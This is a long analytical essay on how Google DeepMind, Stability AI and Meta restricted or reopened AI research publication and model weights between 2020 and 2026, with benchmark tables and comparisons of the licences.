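In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, the research group where the Transformer originated, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Google DeepMind (2023) said the new unit needed to work faster and simplify how it made decisions. DeepMind had its own tradition of publishing important research, the best-known example being AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won Demis Hassabis, who led the laboratory, a share of a Nobel Prize.

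The *Financial Times* reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), it had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now.

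The *Financial Times* spoke to seven current and former research scientists, so its account is better supported than the one of Dean's meeting, though neither named its sources. Three former researchers said Google DeepMind was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini, Google's current family of closed models, look worse than its rivals. The unit had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the unit did not want to seem hostile, and that some researchers left because of the restrictions. One said being unable to publish was a "career killer".

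Google DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research, but it did not deny that its policy had changed. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes the company's position as a commitment to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

Unlike Dean's rule, the embargo sets a fixed six-month delay for one category of paper. Under a strict reading of the 2023 rule, a paper could wait indefinitely for a product. The best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the frontier by only about four months, so a six-month delay could still cover most of the period in which an idea gives its owner an advantage. The delay harms science less than a permanent ban would, provided Google DeepMind publishes when the six months are up. No count of delayed or blocked papers is public, so it's hard to say how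 much research the policy has held back.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, called the policy the end of an era of openness. She said it was hard to imagine Google releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily again (*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025). AlphaFold is a doubtful example, because the reported embargo was aimed at strategic work on generative AI. Google DeepMind still publishes models for biology, including CellGemma, an open model that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, 2026). Her worry seems better founded for general methods of building language models, like the Transformer.

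In August 2026 Google moved control of its AI work from London to Silicon Valley. According to the Greek news site insider.gr, the *Financial Times* described the move as part of a shift from a scientific research culture to a product business. Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, took charge of developing Gemini 4. The new leadership may affect what researchers publish, but the change did not itself place new limits on papers.

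### The earlier "sensitive topics" review

Google had tightened its review of papers once before, in 2020, for different reasons. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that December that researchers now had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. These included:

- analysis of faces and emotions;
- sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation;
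- bias in Google's own services;
- politically or commercially delicate subjects such as China, the oil industry and self-driving vehicles.

Google explained on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Its standard review already checked papers for trade secrets, so the new procedure addressed a different problem, that a paper useless to a competitor could still embarrass Google.

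In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. When researchers wrote a paper about systems that recommend content, a manager told them to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published version said such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity. In another case, researchers had shown that AI models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text. They removed a discussion of the legal risks after a review involving more than 100 emails, and Google then let them publish.

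The best-known dispute that month concerned Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team. She said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of language models, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dave and Dastin could not determine whether her paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review, so her case is weak evidence of how the review worked.

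The 2020 review was mainly about Google's reputation and legal exposure, and Dean's 2023 rule was about competitors using its ideas. The policy reported in 2025 seems to combine both concerns. Its embargo on strategic papers protects ideas, while holding back an unflattering comparison with a rival mainly protects Gemini's reputation. The 2020 review began in June of that year, more than two years before ChatGPT, and had little to do with how advanced Google's models were, so the three episodes aren't simply a steady retreat from publishing.

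Google has separately restricted what some employees may say. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that British staff object to contracts that forbid them from ever criticising the company. In the autumn of 2026, Google removed the ban on criticism after employment ends, but only from new contracts. The clause may discourage people from warning about risks, though it does not determine which papers or models Google releases.

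### Gemma beside Gemini

Google began releasing a new family of open-weight language models, Gemma, in February 2024, a year after Dean's announcement. It has kept the weights of its main Gemini models private. Gemma draws on the same research as Gemini but is small enough for customers to run on their own equipment. Google's *Gemma 4* describes the open models as complementing Gemini.

This table compares the largest Gemma model in each generation with a leading Gemini model of the time, using scores Google reported. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions that OpenAI used to test gpt-oss. Scores on the two tests can't be compared with each other.

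| Gemma generation | Parameters in largest model | Test | Gemma's score | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, February 2024 | 7 billion | MMLU | 64% | 84% (Gemini Ultra) |
| Gemma 2, June 2024 | 27 billion | MMLU | 75% | 86% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | 27 billion | GPQA Diamond | 42% | 65% (Gemini 2.0 Pro) |
| Gemma 4, April 2026 | 31 billion | GPQA Diamond | 84% | 92% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

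The gap on GPQA Diamond shrank from about 22 points to eight, but this understates how far Gemma 4 was behind Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro had little room left to improve on this test, and Google had already released a stronger version, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Gemma 4 scored 19.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 37.5%. On these two tests, Google's best open model was roughly level with its flagship of a year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 84% on GPQA Diamond and 19% on Humanity's Last Exam in March 2025.

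Gemma 4 also trailed other developers' open models. At its launch, the 31-billion-parameter version ranked third among open models on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. By 19 June it was behind seven open-weight entries, all from Chinese developers, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026). Those seven models had at least 24 times as many parameters in total, so Gemma 4 was strong for its size. It scored 1451, against 1475 for the best open-weight model and 1508 for the best closed one. The 57-point gap means people would prefer the closed model's answer about 58% of the time. Arena measures which answers people like, so it may hide larger differences in difficult technical work.

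Gemma 4 had no lead over other open models, much like OpenAI's gpt-oss at its release, but Google has released open models regularly since 2024.

The Gemma Team also disclosed more about Gemma 4 than Google had about PaLM 2. Its report gives exact parameter counts, the number of chips used for training and several new methods, including a way for one model to take in raw sound and images without separate components to process them first. Withholding the network's design would have achieved little, since anyone with the weights can examine it. The weights reveal much less about the training data, and the team disclosed only that it used web documents, code, images and audio up to January 2025.

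Google has made Gemma more open over time. Gemma 3 had restrictive terms, according to Techzine's *Google lanceert Gemma 4 met een breed licentiemodel*, but Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. Google said developers had asked for this. In June 2026 it added a 12-billion-parameter version, which Lacombe and Martins (2026) introduced as a model for laptops in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) report in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that downloads across all generations rose from more than 400 million in April to over a billion in August. In November, Gemma 4 was still the newest generation named in Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* (2026).

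Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's models were no longer competitive with the best American models on tests of intelligence and coding, and some open Chinese models were also ahead. Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June, had missed two release dates. Google loosened Gemma's licence within months of taking the lead, but kept Gemini closed throughout.

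## Stability AI: downloadable weights under tighter licences

Google made Gemma's licence more permissive over time, whereas Stability AI tightened the terms for its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It kept publishing weights, but from late 2023 it attached conditions that the first version did not have. It also withheld some of its larger models.

### What the first licence allowed

Stable Diffusion produces images from written descriptions. Stability built it with outside researchers and published the weights in August 2022. The model needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics card memory, so many people could run it at home. They could also retrain it to copy a particular style, depict a real person or produce pornography. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* credits this freedom with making Stable Diffusion the dominant image model on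 the internet.

The model came with CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a licence from the university research group that had worked on the model with Stability. The licence gives everyone a perpetual, irrevocable right to use, copy, change and redistribute the model without paying. A company may sell what it makes with the model or run the model as a paid service.

In return, users must obey a list of prohibitions and pass it on to anyone they give the model to. The list covers illegal uses, exploiting minors, harassment, harmful disinformation, discrimination, medical advice, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. It does not ban pornography as such or stop anyone from using the model to train a competitor, although a model distilled from Stable Diffusion must carry the same prohibitions. The list is part of the licence, and nothing in the text lets the licensors add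 to it for people who already have the model.

Because of these restrictions on use, Stable Diffusion never met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The licence was still generous, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described it as permissive and open to commercial use. In a statement to the US House of Representatives in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) said it was committed to releasing its models openly so that developers could freely use and adapt them.

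### Non-commercial terms and a $20 membership

Six months after that statement, Stability published Stable Video Diffusion, which turns a still image into a short clip. The licence was Stability AI's *Stable Video Diffusion Non-Commercial Community License Agreement* (2023), dated 21 November.

Stability AI (2023) followed with a more general non-commercial licence on 6 December. It allowed research and other non-commercial use but excluded any "production use". Users could put copies of the model online for others to download, but could not offer it through a hosted service or an API, even if they had added substantial features of their own. The licence was revocable, and anyone whose licence ended had to delete the model and everything they had built from it.

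The December licence also defined "derivative work" broadly, which caused trouble six months later. The term covered modified versions of a model and any new model "derived from" its output. If someone trained an unrelated image generator on pictures made with a Stability model, the new generator would fall under Stability's licence too.

Stability began selling commercial rights the same month through a membership with three tiers. Personal and research use remained free. A Professional membership cost $20 a month and let customers run the models commercially on their own computers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this tier was for businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in institutional funding and fewer than a million active users. Larger businesses had to negotiate an Enterprise membership. Models that Stability had already released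 kept their old licences.

Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, said the company would still publish its models' code and weights. Reddit users argued about whether a product with a fee could be called open source, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Is Offering Paid Membership for Commercial Users* (2023).

When Stability AI introduced the membership, it wrote that the fees would play a "pivotal role" in funding its research. Rumours about its financial stability were already circulating. The company had raised $101 million in 2022, as VentureBeat's *How is Stability AI going to make money* notes, but *Stability AI*, by the investor-research firm Sacra, estimates its revenue at only $1.5 million that year and $8 million in 2023. A Professional membership cost $240 a year, so Stability would have needed about 33,000 Professional members to match its estimated 2023 revenue.

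### Stable Diffusion 3

Stability previewed Stable Diffusion 3 in February 2024. In March Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board, and several other important staff left around the same time, according to the research service SPEEDA Edge. Forbes later reported that the company had pushed Mostaque out for mismanaging it.

On 17 April 2024, Stability began selling access to Stable Diffusion 3 through an API (SiliconANGLE, *Stable Diffusion 3 now available via API providing access to developers*, 2024). In *Stable Diffusion 3 API Now Available*, the company promised that members would soon be able to download the weights and said it was still improving the model before its open release. In 2022, Stability had published the weights first and promised an API afterwards, but this time paying customers had API access for eight weeks before the weights could be downloaded.

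On 12 June Stability published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has 2 billion parameters. It offered the Large and Ultra versions only through its own services, a split similar to the one Google had made between Gemma and Gemini. Anyone could use the Medium weights for free for non-commercial purposes. For commercial use, a small business could buy a "Creator" licence for $20 a month if it was within the Professional membership's limits on revenue, investment and users. Businesses above those limits needed an Enterprise licence.

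The model often drew mangled hands and impossible bodies, and many users thought it was worse than earlier versions. Some blamed Stability for removing sexual images from the training data. Stability had said in its research paper that it filtered out explicit content, but 404 Media could not establish that this caused the errors. Users might have fixed the anatomy by retraining the model, as they had done with its predecessors, but the licence gave them a reason not to.

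Civitai, a website where people share modified versions of image models, banned Stable Diffusion 3 on 17 June. The ban also covered any model trained on images that Stable Diffusion 3 had generated. Justin Maier, Civitai's founder, said the licence seemed to give Stability too much power over such models. He worried that a future owner of Stability could demand fees from the models' creators or force Civitai to remove the models.

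The non-commercial licence of December 2023 supports the first part of Maier's reading, because its definition of a derivative work covers models trained on output. His worry about a new owner was also reasonable given Stability's condition. Kent Keirsey, head of the image-generation company Invoke, complained that people who modified the model would not own their versions. The December licence does give them ownership of their changes, but this is of little use if they have to delete the result when the licence ends.

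Later in June, The Information reported that Stability had obtained rescue funding from a group including Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Stability appointed Prem Akkaraju as chief executive. Meanwhile, Maier, Keirsey and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, announced the Open Model Initiative, which was then mostly a chat server but aimed to support image, video and audio models with more permissive licences.

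### What the Community License gave back

Stability replaced the terms on 5 July 2024, less than four weeks after releasing the Medium weights. Stability AI's *License Update* acknowledged that the model had not met users' expectations and that its licence had caused "confusion and concern". Under the new Community License, anyone with annual revenue below $1 million could register to use the models commercially for free, including in a hosted service. Stability dropped the eligibility tests based on investment and active users, and promised not to limit how many images people could make.

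Two design studios, one with $500,000 in yearly revenue and the other with $2 million, show how the terms changed. Neither has outside investors or many users, and both want to sell images they make with Stability's models.

| Terms | Studio with $500,000 | Studio with $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| First Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Free commercial use | Free commercial use |
| Non-commercial licence, December 2023, without a membership | Research and other non-commercial use only | Research and other non-commercial use only |
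| Membership, December 2023 | Commercial use for $20 a month | Commercial use at a negotiated price |
| Stable Diffusion 3 through the API, April 2024 | Pays for access; cannot download the weights | Pays for access; cannot download the weights |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, June 2024 | Commercial use for $20 a month | Commercial use at a negotiated price |
| Community License, July 2024 | Free commercial use after registering | Commercial use at a negotiated price |

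The July licence saved the smaller studio $240 a year but did not benefit the larger one. A start-up with $500,000 in revenue and $3 million from investors gained more, because under the earlier thresholds it would have had to negotiate an Enterprise deal.

Even for the smaller studio, the new licence was much narrower than the 2022 licence. Under the Community License (Stability AI, 2024), Stability AI could revoke permission, and users could not build or improve a competing foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) with its models or any images from them. The non-commercial licence of December 2023 had not contained that ban. The Community License also kept the definition of a derivative work that had worried Civitai.

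The smaller studio would also lose its licence on the day its revenue, from any source, passed $1 million. It would then have to ask for an Enterprise licence, which Stability may refuse. Anyone whose licence has ended must delete the models and whatever they derived from them. Stability's announcement promised never to ask users who stayed within the licence to delete their fine-tuned models, but that promise would no longer cover the studio. It would be legally obliged to stop using its own work while it negotiated a price.

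Stability probably gave up little money with its July concession. Sacra estimates that the company's revenue rose to $50 million in 2024, mainly from API use and Enterprise licences, and Stability kept charging for both. Matching that revenue would have taken more than 200,000 Professional members. The concession addressed the anger of hobbyists and small businesses, who made many of the improved versions that others used, without exempting the customers most able to pay.

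Civitai eventually accepted Stable Diffusion 3 and was offering the Medium version in its image generator by the following summer. In October 2024, Stability published weights for Stable Diffusion 3.5, including a Large version, under the Community License. Stability had therefore stopped withholding the larger size of its image models within about six months of launching the Stable Diffusion 3 API.

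### New rules for old downloads

Maier had feared that the licence would let someone change its terms later. Stability changed them in July 2025 to ban a type of content.

The Community License requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy, which Stability can update. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), effective from 31 July, prohibits using the models for sexually explicit content. The policy applies even to people who run the weights on their own computers.

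Civitai responded by removing the affected models from its generator, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and all three versions of 3.5. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), it also deleted fewer than 6,000 sexual or other adult images and stopped running 563 modified models, which people could still download. Civitai kept running Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger version from July 2023, which had both come out under the earlier, more permissive type of licence. Users could still make adult images with them.

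So the newer licence gave Stability some control over weights it had already published, at least when the user was a visible business such as Civitai, which complied at once. The effect was small, mainly because most of Civitai's users had stayed with the older models.

A ban on sexual content may protect children and people whose likenesses are misused, and it also protects Stability from lawsuits and bad publicity. Stability had good reason to worry about these risks, because researchers had found more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the dataset behind earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. The company dealt with them by filtering its training data and restricting use, while continuing to publish weights.

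### Stability in 2026, and the FLUX models

Stability has since turned towards music and services for businesses. In May 2026 it released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of four models that generate music and sound effects. The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks* reports that three of them have open weights. The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, is available only through an API or, for companies with an Enterprise licence, to run on their own equipment. The open models use the Community License, and Stability AI's *Select a license* confirms that the revenue limit is still $1 million.

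Stability says it trained the audio models entirely on licensed recordings, and it offers Enterprise customers protection against legal claims. A record company might pay for that protection even if it already had the weights. Stability also sells Brand Studio, launched in April, which helps companies produce advertising images in a consistent style and sometimes uses other developers' models. The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Brand Studio for brand-consistent image generation* describes the product as part of a shift towards commercial products. Stability AI (2026) called itself a leader in AI products for professional creatives when it announced new funding from the entertainment industry in August 2026.

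Some of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion adopted tiers from the beginning at their next company. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, the two people named in the copyright notice of the 2022 licence, co-founded Black Forest Labs after leaving Stability. In August 2024 it launched an image generator, FLUX.1, in three versions:

- FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version with downloadable weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence;
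- FLUX.1 dev, with downloadable weights for non-commercial use;
- FLUX.1 pro, the strongest version, which customers could reach only through an API.

People at Black Forest Labs who had worked on the open release of 2022 also chose to give away a weaker model and sell the best one. The company had no earlier flagship to close, but its choice suggests that Stability's arrangement was more than improvisation by a badly run company.

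### Money pressure and the frontier

There is some evidence that Stability restricted its models as they approached the frontier. When it put Stable Diffusion 3 behind an API, it claimed, based on people's preferences in its own tests, that the model equalled or beat two leading closed image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, at following instructions and drawing legible text. Christian Laforte, then its co-chief executive, told TNW (2024) in June that Stability aimed to "retain its lead at the forefront of image generation". If Stability believed it had such a lead, it had a reason not to release the weights of its Large version.

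But the licences changed before that model existed as a product, and they changed for weak models as well as strong ones. In April 2024 Stability put the same non-commercial terms on a 12-billion-parameter version of its language model Stable LM 2, which was well behind GPT-4. In July it relaxed the licence on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, though there was no sign that its position relative to rivals had changed in three weeks. Competition from FLUX can't explain the timing either, because Black Forest Labs didn't launch its models until August.

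The evidence for a financial motive is stronger. Stability said it needed the membership fees for research, its sales were tiny compared with the $101 million it had raised, and it needed a rescue within months. The new investment in June may have made it easier to relax the licence in July, although the users' revolt is enough to explain that change. Financial pressure alone doesn't explain why Stability kept publishing weights, since it could have tried to sell every new model through an API. But people could already get images from DALL-E or Midjourney, which were better known. Stability could offer them a model they could take apart and change, and it would have lost that advantage if it had stopped releasing weights.

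## Meta: from Llama to Muse Spark, and smaller open models again

Unlike Stability AI, which tightened its licences but kept publishing weights, Meta loosened the terms on its Llama language models in 2023 and 2024, even as the models improved. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of its next flagship, Muse Spark. Four months later it began publishing weights again, though not those of its best models.

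### Llama opens up, 2023 to 2024

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta described the method in a paper and reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most tests.

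About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and the files spread through BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before sharing the model.

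Despite the leak, Meta let almost anyone download its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023 and use it commercially for free. The licence required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, which Meta could refuse. It also barred everyone from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve a competing language model.

The first limit affected only a few very large companies, such as Google and Apple. It was based on user numbers when Llama 2 was released, so a start-up that later grew past 700 million users would keep its rights. Stability's 2024 Community License was much harsher on growing businesses.

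Llama 2 was well behind the frontier. By Meta's own figures, the largest version scored 69% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 70% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4. So far, this fits the idea that developers give away models that trail the best.

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. The largest version had 405 billion parameters and scored 88.6% on MMLU in Meta's tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%. Leading models were already scoring near the maximum on MMLU, so the benchmark may have hidden real differences between the three, but Llama 3.1 was at least close to the frontier and was the strongest open-weight model when it came out. Meta still published the weights, along with a long paper on how it had trained the model.

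Meta also relaxed the licence to let developers train other models on Llama's outputs, provided they put "Llama" at the start of each new model's name.

Zuckerberg accompanied the release with a letter defending open source. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future". He argued that it would give more people access to AI, stop a few companies from concentrating power, and make the technology safer. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not make its money by selling access to models.

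The letter did not promise to publish every future model. On a podcast the same year, Zuckerberg said that open-sourcing AI might not be safe if its capabilities changed significantly.

### The 2025 change in stated policy

Meta first pulled back from open releases in September 2024, when it excluded people and companies based in the European Union from its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images, blaming uncertain regulation. It did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025.

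Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and said it was still training a much larger one, Behemoth, which it never released. The two models' scores disappointed many people, and critics alleged that Meta had manipulated the benchmark results.

Zuckerberg then reorganised Meta's AI work. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the hiring spree that followed, with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta named the new group Meta Superintelligence Labs, after hypothetical AI that would far exceed human ability. The *New York Times* reported in July that Wang and a few colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model. Meta replied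 that its position on open source had not changed.

At the end of that month, Zuckerberg published a memo on "personal superintelligence". He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of advanced AI. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to share less.

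Zuckerberg had already mentioned the exception on the podcast, and the memo made it more prominent. The memo did not restrict any model. People could still download Llama 4, and Maverick remained Meta's latest flagship for another eight months.

Meta was further behind the frontier at the time of the July 2025 memo than it had been a year earlier, when Zuckerberg wrote the letter. This fits poorly with the view that developers close because they have reached the frontier, although he may have been thinking ahead to the models he expected his expensive new team to build. Meta's public commitment to openness weakened while its models were doing badly, and only the later decision about Muse Spark came when they were doing well.

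### Muse Spark, April 2026

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing the weights. People could use it free on Meta's website and in its AI app, and a few selected partners could try it through a private API. Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and its smart glasses. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Muse Spark was more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because businesses could buy access to those.

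Meta also disclosed less about the model. It left out the number of parameters, the network's design and the training data, all of which it had described at least in part for Llama. Its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), included some research results, but not enough for anyone to reproduce the model. For example, Meta reported that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power, and that penalising the model for thinking too long taught it to solve problems in fewer steps.

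Muse Spark, released in 2026, was the first of Meta's main language models whose weights it withheld. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls it Meta's first AI model without open weights, but Meta had already withheld a speech generator called Voicebox in 2023 because people might misuse it. At the time, Meta was releasing Llama 2 to almost everyone.

Meta presented the closure as possibly temporary but gave no date for an open release. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), the company said it hoped to open-source future versions, Wang said it planned to, and Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

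### How close Muse Spark was to the frontier

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, had early access to Muse Spark. Its Intelligence Index combines ten benchmarks into one score. Muse Spark scored 52, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. It ranked fourth, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 53 and two models tied at 57, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The gap varied considerably by type of task, as these results from Artificial Analysis show. MMMU Pro tests how well a model solves problems that involve images.

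| Test | Muse Spark | Best rival | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 52 | 57 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4) | 5 points |
| Coding Index | 47 | 57 (GPT-5.4) | 10 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39.9% | 44.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 4.8 points |
| MMMU Pro | 81% | 82% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1 point |

Muse Spark was nearly level with the best models at interpreting images but clearly behind at programming, which many businesses pay for. The ranking also left out Anthropic's new Mythos model, which The Decoder thought had already set a higher standard. Including Mythos would probably have widened the gap between Muse Spark and the top model.

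Muse Spark's lead over open models was smaller than its jump from Llama 4 might suggest. Artificial Analysis ranked it above GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but The Decoder's report on the ranking does not give GLM-5.1's score. Epoch AI's separate index allows a rough estimate of the lead. If the frontier was at about 158, roughly GPT-5.5's score that spring, and the best open model trailed it by the average eight points, that model would have scored about 150, five points below the central estimate for Muse Spark. Given the wide margin of error, the true lead could have been much smaller.

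The change from Llama 4 to Muse Spark fits the supposed pattern. Meta released the weights of Llama 4, which was far behind the frontier, and withheld those of Muse Spark, which was close to it and probably ahead of every open model. But Llama 3.1 had also been close to the frontier and ahead of other open models, and Meta released its weights. Being close to the frontier and ahead of open models can't have been enough to make Meta close a model, so something else must have changed between 2024 and 2026. The obvious candidates are Meta's leadership, how much it had spent, and what the models could do.

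### The paid API and Muse Glimmer

Meta started selling access to its models on 9 July 2026, when it released Muse Spark 1.1 through a new service called the Meta Model API. According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg said the company was focusing on strong models "at very low cost". The software engineer Addy Osmani collected reactions from developers, many of whom liked the price but regretted that the model was closed, because they had built their own projects on Llama. In *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, Osmani suggested that Meta could win them back with an open model slightly weaker than its closed flagship.

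Meta did this a month later, on 10 August, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model meant to run on a laptop or desktop computer. Meta trained it on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark, a technique called distillation. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, it outperformed two open models of similar size on benchmarks, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B.

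Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, the same licence as gpt-oss and Gemma 4. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Anyone could now use a Meta language model without a limit on the number of users or a rule about naming. Glimmer's licence was more open than any Llama licence, but the model was much weaker than the one Meta had trained it on.

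On the same day, Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words titled "The Future is for Everyone". Entrepreneur India's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Meta's Muse Glimmer AI Model* reports that he argued against a handful of companies controlling powerful AI and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He also wanted American open models to be the best in the world as Chinese ones approached the frontier, and he asked Washington to remove obstacles for American developers instead of restricting access to foreign models.

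Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggested another motive for openness, which was to set Meta apart and reassure investors after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) likewise treated the announcement as a fresh start for a struggling strategy.

In the more significant part of the announcement, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) reported that the release would happen in the coming weeks. Publishing the weights immediately would have given Meta an open-weight flagship again.

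### Muse Wonder first, then Muse Spark Open

Meta took a little over nine weeks to release the promised weights, which it published on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. By then, the August model was no longer its flagship. Three days earlier, Meta had launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models. It also had a newer version of Spark, 1.3.

| Model | Release in 2026 | How people could use it at release |
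|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Meta's own products; private API preview |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Paid API |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Downloadable weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Paid API; Meta's programming tool, Muse Code |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Muse Code subscribers only |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Downloadable weights, licence with commercial limits |
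| Muse Ember | 9 November | Paid API |

Muse Spark Open is still a substantial release. It has 816 billion parameters, 27 times as many as Glimmer, and uses 42 billion of them to process each word or part of a word. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with a terabyte of memory between them, can hold the whole model. Few people own such equipment, but several cloud companies began offering the model the day it was released, so Meta does not control all access to it.

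The licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Meta said it has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some must pay or ask permission. Meta has returned to a licence similar to Llama's for its large open model and kept the permissive licence for the small one.

Meta's claim in the title covers only American models, but its own tests also compared Muse Spark Open with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Arabic-language news site Arab 48 (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one programming test and Kimi K3 scored 85, though Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using software tools. So at least in programming, Meta's model was no stronger than what the public could already download.

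Muse Wonder Full was much closer to the frontier. In October it scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index, two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. These scores can't be compared with April's. GPT-5.4 scored 57 in the spring, and a later OpenAI flagship is unlikely to be worse, so Artificial Analysis presumably made its index harder. But Meta's gap to the leader still shrank, from five points in April's ranking to two in October's.

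Meta also charged more for Muse Wonder, which cost as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and didn't offer Muse Wonder Full through the public API. Outside Meta, only subscribers to Muse Code, reportedly on plans costing $50 or $200 a month, could use Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the company will use Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone who uses its Muse app, but offering models through an app doesn't release their weights.

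In an interview a few weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had criticised laboratories that trained advanced models and didn't release them (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*). By "release" he could have meant either selling access or publishing weights. Meta's treatment of Muse Wonder is consistent with his argument only if he meant selling access.

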